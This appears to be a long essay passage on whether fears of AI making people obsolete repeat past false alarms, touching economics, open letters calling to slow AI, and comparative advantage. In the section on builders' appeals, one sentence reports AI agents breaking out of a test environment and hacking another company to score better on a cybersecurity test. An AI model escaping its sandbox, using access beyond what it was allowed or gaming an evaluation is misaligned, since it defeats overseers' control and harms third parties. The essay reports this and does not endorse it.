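A longer list that nobody had compiled to make a point would be better evidence, but someone would still have to decide what belongs on it. Induction, or reasoning from past cases to a new one, works only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever caused the outcome. Any event belongs to many groups of similar events, and the prediction can depend on which group one picks. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For AI, the possible groups include the following.

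| Past cases | How the fears turned out |
|---|---|
| A new product will corrupt or injure its users (coffee, radio, margarine) | Often false, though not for tobacco |
| A machine will ruin a particular trade (power looms, shearing frames) | Sometimes true |
| Human labour in general will run out (Keynes, the committee of 1964, Leontief) | Not borne out so far, but there are few cases |
| Machines will learn most new tasks as fast as people do | No past cases |

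A person could pick whichever row suited them, so it is better to choose by asking why the earlier forecasts failed. They failed largely because people got the new tasks, so the record applies to AI only if people keep getting them. The record is some evidence that they will, since the pattern held through steam, electricity and computers, which were very different technologies. But none of those could learn new work for itself, so the record includes no test of the feature that matters most.

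Some alarms also look false only because people acted on them. Governments prevented the collapse of the ozone layer by restricting the chemicals that were destroying it. The Year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify, because programmers did an enormous amount of work to fix it, but many small businesses that did nothing seem to have avoided trouble too. Using the list to judge whether humans will become obsolete as a species has a further problem, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Every such prediction on the list is therefore bound to be false.

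A much better argument for treating past false alarms as evidence is that a record of failure makes the people who raise the alarm, and their methods, less credible. If a smoke detector goes off whenever somebody makes toast, the family soon stops running outside, and they are right to stop even if they don't know how the detector works.

Past false alarms count against warnings about AI to the extent that both come from similar sources or rest on similar evidence. The monk who denounced printing and the dairy farmers who denounced margarine both stood to lose money, and warnings from people in that position deserve less weight. The alarms of the 1930s and 1960s followed a rise in unemployment, so their failure counts against a warning about AI that rests on a bad year for hiring. It counts less against a warning that rests on careful tests of what AI systems can do, but it still counts somewhat,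 because the committee of 1964 also based its forecast on what it believed computers could do.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not an estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose that people have raised 20 alarms of the same kind, and that all 20 were false. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. If something has happened s times in n trials, and beforehand one thought every possible frequency equally likely, the chance that it will happen next time is

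(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Here s is 0 and n is 20, so the next alarm has a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or about 4.5 percent. That is low, but few people would board an aeroplane with the same chance of crashing.

Now suppose we find evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the alarm is true as if it is false. A chance of 1 in 22 means odds of 1 to 21. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies those odds by ten, giving 10 to 21. The chance that the alarm is true is then 10 in 31, or about 32 percent.

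The result depends heavily on both the length of the record and the strength of the evidence.

| False alarms so far | No new evidence | Evidence 10 times likelier if true | Evidence 100 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 63% | 94% |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Two people can therefore agree about the history and still disagree about AI, because they disagree about which evidence deserves a factor of ten. A sceptic might say that high test scores deserve a factor close to one, since AI systems would be getting better at tests whether or not people were going to run out of work. The sceptic can add that impressive machines accompanied the earlier alarms too. If such evidence came with all 20 false alarms, the 4.5 percent already reflects it, and multiplying by ten would count it twice. This is the most defensible form of the reply that people have always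 said "this time is different".

The worrier has to show how AI differs from the technologies behind earlier alarms. One candidate is that AI systems learn tasks nobody specifically designed them to do, which neither a power loom nor a 1964 computer could do. It would be stronger evidence if new kinds of work regularly went to machines from the start. But the census index could not show this directly, because Autor and colleagues had no way to measure new tasks that went to machines.

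## Does the worry commit anyone to opposing all technology?

According to the progress charge, anyone who objects to AI because it makes people obsolete must also object to the tractor, since the tractor made people obsolete too. This is a claim about consistency, so the record of false alarms cannot settle it. A person could be wrong about what AI will do and still have no objection to tractors.

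One way to check the charge is to ask whether the worry's first two premises hold for other technologies: whether each technology could do nearly everything people do, and whether others would then stop needing people.

### The loom, the cash machine, the bomb and AGI

The power loom could weave cloth but not lay bricks or keep accounts, so employers still needed people for other work after they stopped needing handloom weavers. The government still needed soldiers, including those it sent to protect the looms. The loom did the weavers terrible harm, but it did not come close to making people unnecessary.

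The cash machine did much less harm. The economist James Bessen found that the average bank branch in an American city went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall.

People fear nuclear weapons because they could kill nearly everyone. The weapons took hardly anyone's job, and though they may let a government manage with a smaller army, the government still needs taxpayers and officials. Someone who fears extinction therefore has a reason to oppose both nuclear weapons and an AI system that nobody can control, a reason unrelated to whether they save labour.

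With good enough robots, AGI could do both the physical and the mental work that people do. Whether others would then stop needing people is a separate question.

| Technology | Can it do nearly everything people do? | Would others stop needing people in general? | Could it end or replace humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | No | No | No |
| Cash machine | No | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes, by killing people |
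| AGI | Yes for mental work, and for the rest with robots | Disputed | Possibly, if people lose control of it |

### Two arguments that sound alike

People often express the worry by saying that it is wrong to take away someone's livelihood. Written out, that becomes the following argument.

1. It is wrong to introduce a machine that makes anyone unnecessary for work they now do.
2. Every labour-saving machine makes someone unnecessary for work they now do.
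3. Therefore it is wrong to introduce any labour-saving machine.

The progress charge is right about anyone who accepts this. If nobody should use AI to make illustrations because illustrators will lose work, then nobody should have used cameras, which took work from portrait painters. (An illustrator who objects because a company trained its system on her drawings without asking has a different complaint, and it doesn't apply to cameras.)

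A more careful worrier would argue like this.

1. People can lose one kind of work without disaster as long as others still need them for something else.
2. It is wrong to introduce a machine that leaves nearly everyone with nothing that others need from them, unless people have first secured their income, influence and sense of purpose in some other way.
3. AGI may be such a machine. The power loom and the cash machine were not.
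4. Therefore there is a reason to hold back AGI until people have those safeguards, and it never applied to the loom or the cash machine.

Harmless steps can add up to a harmful total, so the worry can be reasonable even if AGI differs from earlier machines only in degree. A defender of the charge will reply that each machine takes over a few tasks, AGI takes over the rest, and if every step was acceptable, so is the whole. But that reasoning fails for fishing, where one more boat does no damage to a healthy stock of cod, and neither do the next ten. With enough boats, the cod cannot breed fast enough and the fishery collapses, as it did off Newfoundland in the early 1990s. Someone could have objected to the last thousand boats without opposing fishing.

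The comparison also helps the critic. No single AI product on sale today makes humanity obsolete, just as no single boat destroys a fishery. A chatbot that answers calls for an insurance company does roughly what the cash machine did, so the careful argument gives little reason to object to it. Much of the AI that people complain about is like this. Anyone who wants to stop it must either find another reason or accept the argument that would also rule out the camera.

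A person can object to the harm the power loom did to weavers without wanting a world with no looms. The careful argument may seem to take that harm too lightly, since a weaver of fifty had very little else to offer that anyone needed. But someone with this concern can ask for higher wages, as the cotton weavers did when they petitioned for a minimum wage, or for compensation or a slower introduction of the loom.

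The charge is closest to true for obsolescence in the personal sense. If people are worse off whenever a machine does something they took pride in, then satnav was bad for taxi drivers and the pocket calculator was bad for anyone good at sums. A worrier can answer that only losing nearly all of these sources of pride would be serious. But a displaced worker can replace a lost wage more easily than pride in a particular skill, so the small losses are harder to dismiss.

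### What worried people have asked for

The best-known request to slow AI down is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. More than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and it had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. The signers feared "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and asked whether people should automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones".

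The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The letter says this does not mean a pause on AI development in general. Researchers should spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, and everyone could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems they already had. A footnote lists examples of what society had already held back, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

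One sentence in the letter does sound like a rule against new technology: people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody could have met that standard for electricity in 1880. The signers limited it by adding that the required confidence should increase with the size of the potential effects, so a better spreadsheet would need very little of it. But they did not explain how anyone could become confident about a system before building it.

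In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the institute, was more exact about what to stop. He defines AGI as *autonomous* general intelligence, a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a program that is very capable but only predicts the shapes of proteins, or a self-driving car, which acts by itself but only drives. He proposes legal limits on the computing used to train and run AI, and strict liability for the makers of systems that combine all three properties. Companies could go on building what he calls tool AI.

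This proposal would leave nearly all technology unrestricted, including much of AI. Its weakness is that the three properties come in degrees. An AI agent that can plan and complete a day's programming work already has a fair amount of each, so his limit would now affect products that people use and like.

The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute released on 22 October 2025, lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" as a concern, along with loss of freedom and possible extinction. It begins with the hope that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The signers want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and until the public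 strongly supports it. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures. One signer was the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose research with Pascual Restrepo explains how new tasks kept people in work.

Signers disagree about how much they asked for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The second reading fits the words better, because nobody can say when, if ever, the two conditions would be met. But the ban would cover only one kind of machine, which does not yet exist. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, wanted people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools"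 that cure diseases.

### When the builders ask

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing the automated development of AI, in case that became necessary. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had spoken to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

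Anyone could sign the earlier appeals. The Future of Life Institute says that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 statement, but not how many. By contrast, all of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

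Some of the signers, such as a recruiter and an account executive, don't build AI themselves, but others include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints a rough count that puts the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees did not sign, which could reflect disagreement, caution or lack of interest.

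The signers disagreed about whether AI development should stop. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was against stopping and sided with those who want to eliminate death and disease, while another thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge for improving commutes.

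Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, though without halting training. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
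- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because AI models could not yet act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two would let researchers learn a great deal. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

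Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies need to control the pace of frontier AI development. Governments were less keen. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Both objections are about who gets ahead, and neither accuses Amodei of disliking progress.

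He runs a company that builds AI and expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so it would be strange to accuse him of opposing all technology. Some cynics think he is advertising his company before it sells shares, and a leading company could gain from rules that hold back its rivals. Even if they are right, his fault would be caring too much about profit, not opposing technology. His essays and *Pacing the Frontier* are mostly about losing control of machines, so people who fear for their jobs cannot claim all of these signers as allies.

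### Doing things in the right order

Many of these proposals rest on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. The idea is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could threaten human survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers.

The idea does not require anyone to prevent an invention forever. Suppose that cheap equipment for making viruses will arrive in 2035 and a method of producing vaccines within a week will arrive in 2040. The world would be badly exposed for five years. If governments pay to bring the vaccine method forward to 2034, or delay the virus equipment until 2041, both technologies still arrive but the world avoids the period of exposure. Amodei's proposal is similar, since he wants methods of understanding and controlling AI to catch up with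 its abilities.

It is hard to tell in advance which technologies will protect people. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI systems on human judgments of their answers. The method made the systems behave better, but it also made them much more useful, which helped set off the commercial race that many of the same researchers now want to slow. A government that tries to control the order in which technologies arrive will sometimes speed up the wrong one. Still, someone who wants some technologies to arrive sooner can hardly oppose all of them.

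### The public, and the real opponents

The people who write open letters may not be typical of those who worry. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the other 95 percent would include people who had no opinion or would be content with a few rules. The institute also had an interest in the result.

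In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Yet about two thirds thought that AI should play at least some role in developing new medicines. Even if everyone outside the concerned half held that view, at least roughly a third of the concerned must have held it too. So many worried people want AI for some purposes. The survey does not show what the most worried people think of vaccines, nuclear power or self-service tills. Asking the same people about all of these would be a better test of the charge.

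Some people do oppose modern technology. In *Notes towards a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), the American writer Chellis Glendinning proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and genetic engineering technologies. Even she wanted new technologies to replace them, provided they were local in scale and supported political freedom. Theodore Kaczynski, who was far more extreme, called the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race, and killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995.

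The charge fits Kaczynski exactly and Glendinning fairly well, and it may fit more people in future. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a warning that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If so, some of AI's most enthusiastic promoters are adding to the opposition they complain about.

### The case against selective caution

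Defenders of progress can argue that opposing one important technology does much the same damage as opposing all technology, so they do not need to show that worried people hate technology.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, treats people who want to restrict one technology and people who want to end growth as parts of a single campaign. His list of bad ideas includes concern about existential risk and "tech ethics" alongside opposition to economic growth. He also writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. His claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths is much stronger than his claim that the two groups belong together.

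His firm, a16z, returned to the subject in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), which treats the fear of obsolescence as another case of the lump-of-labour fallacy. Some of its examples are good. American travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, but the rest found other work, and the pay of the agents who stayed rose from 87 to 99 percent of the average weekly wage. After the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about a million and a half financial analysts.

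The essay is less convincing about machines that can think. It grants that the price of cognition is collapsing, and argues that people will therefore want much more of it, just as cheap fossil fuels led to the invention of plastics as well as replacing whalers and woodcutters. People probably will want more thinking, but machines may do the extra work, as in Susskind's example of satnav. Demand for energy grew enormously too, without restoring the whalers' jobs. A reader also objected in the comments that the historical changes took between 20 and 50 years, which gave people time to adjust. The essay deals only with employment, not with political obsolescence or extinction.

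Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave an answer more sympathetic to the fear of obsolescence in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). He rejected the aim of using a central superintelligence to automate all valuable work while humanity lives on a dole. His remedy was to give everyone a superintelligence of their own rather than to slow down. This may protect people's freedom to pursue their own aims, but it would do less for their wages, because an employer who can run the same system has no need to hire a person to run it.

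### What a year's delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Each year that a disease goes uncured, more people die as he did, and their deaths matter as much as deaths in a catastrophe that may never happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths. Suppose also that the delay would make a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people less likely. The delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than 10 million in 8 billion, or 1 in 800.

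Someone who thinks that extinction is a serious possibility, and that a year of research would make it noticeably less likely, can accept waiting a year longer for the cures AI might bring. But the delay has to reduce the risk. If careful companies wait while reckless ones catch up, the cures still come later and the danger may even grow.

Someone who worries about jobs has a much weaker case for slowing AI. Governments can support the unemployed, but they cannot bring back people who died waiting for a treatment. If slowing AI really would cause anything like 10 million deaths a year, it would be very hard to justify doing so to protect jobs. The harm from delay therefore counts most heavily against the economic and personal versions of the worry.

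Those who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* reply that specialised tools can deliver the cures without superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, one of the signers, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". He may be right about some diseases, since specialised AI is already good at predicting the shapes of proteins. But nobody knows how many cures need a system that can read all the literature, form its own hypotheses and plan the experiments. If most do, the choice between tools and superintelligence is much harder than the signers suggest.

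### Does caution spread?

Andreessen and others also fear that caution about one technology will spread to harmless ones. Four earlier cases point in different directions.

| Technology | What people restricted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulators added requirements for all reactors, and some countries closed theirs | American utilities started almost no new reactors for about thirty years after 1979 |
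| Genetically modified crops | The European Union approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004 | European farmers still grow very few |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists suspended certain experiments in 1974 | Most of the work resumed under safety rules, and the field flourished |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out | Manufacturers found substitutes, and refrigerators and spray cans remained |

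Nuclear power is the best example for those who fear that caution spreads. The public connected reactors with bombs, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania strengthened opposition although it killed nobody. High costs and slow growth in demand for electricity also held reactors back. Coal supplied much of the electricity instead, and its air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

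Distrust of genetically modified crops lasted long after large scientific reviews had found them as safe to eat as ordinary ones. In 2000, scientists announced golden rice, which they had engineered to prevent blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines first allowed farmers to grow it commercially in 2021, and a court withdrew the permit in 2024.

The biologists who suspended their own experiments in 1974 had the opposite experience. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, sorted experiments by their possible danger, and set precautions for each level. The most worrying experiments remained off limits. As evidence of safety accumulated, the authorities relaxed the rules, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

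Caution did the least damage where people restricted something narrow and could lift or replace the restriction. The biologists named particular experiments and had a way to resume them. The ozone agreement covered a class of chemicals that industry could replace. Opponents of nuclear power and modified crops tended to object to the whole category, so a good safety record for one reactor or one crop did little to change their minds.

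By this standard, the *Statement on Superintelligence* carries some risk. Its target is narrow, but it requires strong public support as well as scientific agreement, and the European public still did not support genetically modified crops decades after most scientists were satisfied. Amodei's plan is closer to what the biologists did. But the biologists worked mainly in universities and had little money at stake, while AI companies are competing for enormous profits and governments are competing for military advantage. That makes a promise to go slowly much harder to trust, so Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company.

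## Will people always have work because of comparative advantage?

Someone can worry about AI without opposing technology and still be wrong about jobs. According to one well-known argument, even if AI becomes better than people at every task, as the worrier expects, people will still have paid work because of comparative advantage. If that work also pays enough, this argument provides the reason the coexistence argument lacked for thinking that people can live on whatever work machines leave undone.

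David Ricardo published the principle in 1817, in the first edition of the book to which he later added his chapter on machinery. In his example, making a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year in England and 90 in Portugal. Making a certain amount of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both, but both countries can still gain if England makes the cloth and Portugal the wine. This is because England gives up less wine to make the cloth. The 90 men who make Portugal's cloth could instead make nine eighths of that amount of wine in a year, while the 100 who make England's could make only five sixths of it.

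The opportunity cost of using time or resources for one thing is the value of their next best use. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if they are worse at it. Econlib gives the example of a master weaver who can wind bobbins faster than his apprentice. Every hour he spends winding is an hour away from the loom, where his skill is worth much more, so he leaves the winding to the apprentice.

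### A person and a server

Suppose that in one hour a server running an AI system can write 100 reports or draw 50 designs, and a person can write 2 reports or draw a tenth of a design.

| | Output in an hour | Cost of one report | Cost of one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 100 reports or 50 designs | 0.5 designs | 2 reports |
| Person | 2 reports or 0.1 designs | 0.05 designs | 20 reports |

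The server is 50 times as fast as the person at reports and 500 times as fast at designs. But in the time each takes to write a report, the person could complete only a twentieth of a design, while the server could complete half of one, so the person should write reports.

To see the gain, suppose that a company has one hour of the server's time and one hour of the person's, and needs two reports. If the server writes them, it takes 72 seconds and then draws 49 designs in the rest of the hour. The person draws a tenth of a design in that hour, for a total of 49.1. If the person writes the reports instead, the server draws 50 designs.

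If the server rents for $100 an hour, the 72 seconds it takes to write two reports cost $2. Nobody will pay her more than $2 an hour to write the same two reports, so her pay can never exceed one fiftieth of the server's rent. Her pay will be close to that limit if servers are also writing some reports, because employers will then compete to hire anyone who can write them for less. If people can write all the reports that anyone wants, her pay may be lower.

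The economist Josh Hendrickson states the general rule in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026). People should do a task *j* whenever

w / L(j) < c / A(j),

where w is the hourly wage, c is the price of a unit of compute, and L(j) and A(j) are the amounts that a person and a unit of compute can produce. For reports, this means that w/2 must be less than c/100, so w must be less than c/50.

Now let the server's rental fall from $100 to $1.

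| | Server at $100 an hour | Server at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the person can earn in an hour | $2 | 2 cents |
| Reports that this buys | 2 | 2 |
| Designs that this buys | 1 | 1 |
| Hours of work needed to rent a room at $200 a month | 100 | 10,000 |

She still has a comparative advantage in reports and can find work. If reports and designs were all she bought, she would be no worse off. But she also needs a room, and even if she worked all of the roughly 730 hours in a month, she could no longer pay the rent. AI might make building cheaper, but it does not create more land. Like many of the handloom weavers, she would have work but could not live on it. Her pay would fall just as far if the server's rental stayed at $100 and the server became 100 times as fast at both reports and designs. With a legal minimum wage of even $1, she would have no job.

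### Will AI stay expensive?

Whether the person in the example can earn a living depends on what an hour of AI costs compared with food and housing. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks AI may stay expensive. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argued that compute will always be limited, so people will have to choose what to use it for. In his example, an AI doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's only $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so it is better used there, and the human doctor keeps her job.

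This works as long as there is more engineering worth $2,000 to do. Once there is enough compute for all of it, the next unit goes to the next most valuable use, and eventually to medicine.

Readers told Smith that he was underestimating how cheap compute would become. He replied that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would want more from AI, and this would raise AI's opportunity cost without limit. He is right that comparative advantage never disappears. But people can spend more and more on AI in total while each hour of it gets cheaper, as they have done with computing for decades. Demand for AI boomed between 2022 and 2024, yet the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold, according to a Stanford report cited by Econlib.

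Econlib expects this to slow down, since even transistors with gates one carbon atom wide would be only about 140 times as dense as today's. But transistors shrank very little in those two years, so most of the 280-fold fall must have come from elsewhere, such as better software. A limit on transistor density also wouldn't restrict how many chips can be made.

For now, the price of AI protects some jobs. Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech, a research group, writes in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026) that companies will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what it can do in a demonstration. By the same reasoning, these jobs lose that protection when the price falls far enough.

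Hendrickson argues instead that as AI improves, companies want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. On this account, people would keep finding work because their pay falls. He accepts that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone ended up at subsistence. He adds that cheap labour also encourages people to invent new work for it, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory.

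Smith also uses a textbook example in which a venture capitalist named Marc hires a secretary despite typing faster himself, because his time is better spent on deals. Marc's time is limited because there is only one of him. If he could make a thousand copies of himself, they might do every deal worth doing and still have time to type. AI systems can be copied this way. A reader commenting on *What about the horses?* estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, and starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

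Each copy still needs a server, so copying does not make AI free, but factories can make more servers. If a server rents for much more than it costs to build and run, companies will build more until the rent falls. In the long run, the person in the example can earn at most about one fiftieth of what it costs to supply an hour of server time. That cost will fall further if machines take over the mining, construction and chipmaking.

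Teaching an AI system a task can also be expensive, even if copying the system afterwards is cheap. Lashkari, Li and colleagues studied computer vision in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*. A company may have to pay to adapt a vision system before it can inspect a single product. They found that scale accounts for about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in AI's comparative advantage, so people should keep an advantage for longer in work that isn't needed often. But cheaper compute also lowers the cost of training, and the paper's model still projects that automation will reach firms with 60 percent of employment by 2035.

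### When people and AI need the same things

Smith acknowledged a serious exception. People do not need compute to live, but they do need energy, and owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or even food. He thought this was unlikely, partly because turning energy into compute is difficult. The cost of a chip factory, for example, has tended to double every four years.

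Steve Newman, who writes about AI, pressed Smith on this in emails in March 2024 and published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why someone who cared only about material wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing inefficient workers instead of building more chip factories. He argued that farmland could hold solar panels and that the electricity that lights homes could power construction. If the newest kind of factory became too expensive, he added, companies could build more of the previous kind. Smith agreed with that last point.

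Ricardo had seen the same difficulty in his own example. He wrote that if capital and workers could move freely from England to Portugal, the owners of capital would gain by making both the cloth and the wine there. England kept its cloth industry because its capital and workers stayed in England. But land, energy and investment can move quite easily from uses that support people to uses that support AI.

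The economist Paul Krugman thinks this is already happening to investment. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, he writes that a large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The same money invested elsewhere would on average equip more than 10,000 workers. He estimates that the data centres that companies will build by 2032 will employ about ten million fewer people than the same capital would have employed elsewhere. He expects this to lower wages rather than put ten million people out of work. His estimate assumes that the money would otherwise have gone into ordinary investment, and it leaves out people whose work becomes more valuable because they can use the AI.

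Newman and Smith ended up agreeing that there should be plenty of work if something limits the supply of AI without limiting people. Otherwise, they agreed, governments could create such a limit by restricting the energy that data centres use, or could share out the income from natural resources so that people did not need jobs. If governments did neither, a large part of the population might become very poor, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. When he republished his essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had only said plentiful, high-paying jobs were possible, and he now described the essay as an argument for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. That position is sensible, but it depends on political action, whereas many readers thought comparative advantage would protect jobs by itself.

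### Work that is not worth giving to a person

The principle might not guarantee even badly paid work. Ricardo's example assumes that dealing with the other party costs nothing and that English cloth is as good as Portuguese cloth. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman argues that neither assumption will hold for people and advanced AI.

The server in the example writes a report in 36 seconds. If it has to spend 36 seconds explaining the assignment to a person or checking what she wrote, hiring her saves no time, so her work is worth nothing even if she does it for free. Newman expects that AI would finish many jobs before a customer could explain them to a person.

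Quality can have the same effect. Smith's AI appointment was worth $1,000 to the patient and the human one $200. If the AI appointment costs $700, the patient gains $300, which is more than the $200 he would gain from seeing the human doctor for free. Seeing five human doctors would not make up the difference. The same goes for any job in which a mistake wastes something valuable. A delivery company, for example, would not lend a van to an unpaid driver who was much more likely than an AI to crash it.

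A reader replied to Newman that AI would be so busy curing diseases and developing fusion power that hardly anyone could afford to use it for lesser jobs. The patient would prefer a human doctor who charged $100 if the AI appointment cost $950, so this reply also depends on AI staying expensive.

Legal and practical risks can also favour human workers. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) gives surgery, aviation and structural engineering as examples of work in which one error can cost far more than automation saves, so human supervision may be worth paying for. This argument holds while people catch errors that machines miss, but if people start to add more errors than they catch, the high cost of errors becomes a reason to remove them.

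People also need time to retrain. Smith imagined that AI might take over medicine and that ten years later, after the medical schools had closed, human doctors might be needed again because compute had better uses.

The LessWrong essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026), by claywren, accepts that people may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, but argues that we can't infer from this how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, or who will get the gains. An art director whose judgement makes AI more useful may do very well, while the twenty people who used to work under her do not.

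Ricardo devised the principle of comparative advantage to explain trade between countries, which can raise total output while leaving some workers worse off. As manufacturing moved to China and other countries with lower costs, world output grew and consumers got cheaper goods. But many American factory workers, especially in the Midwest, lost their jobs and never recovered. The winners could have compensated them and still come out ahead, but mostly they did not.

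One of claywren's readers replied that the things people buy will get cheaper too, so what matters is whether wages or prices fall faster. That is the right question, but the answer will differ between goods. The person in the example can still afford reports but not land.

### What happened to horses

For most of the nineteenth century, people who predicted the end of the horse were wrong. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, so some observers expected canals to reduce the number of horses, but cheaper transport led people to move far more goods. Railways ruined the coaches that competed with them directly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

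Albrecht's figures put the number of horses in the United States at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. Cars, lorries and tractors could then do nearly everything horses did. By 1950 the number of horses had fallen by about 70 percent from its peak, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

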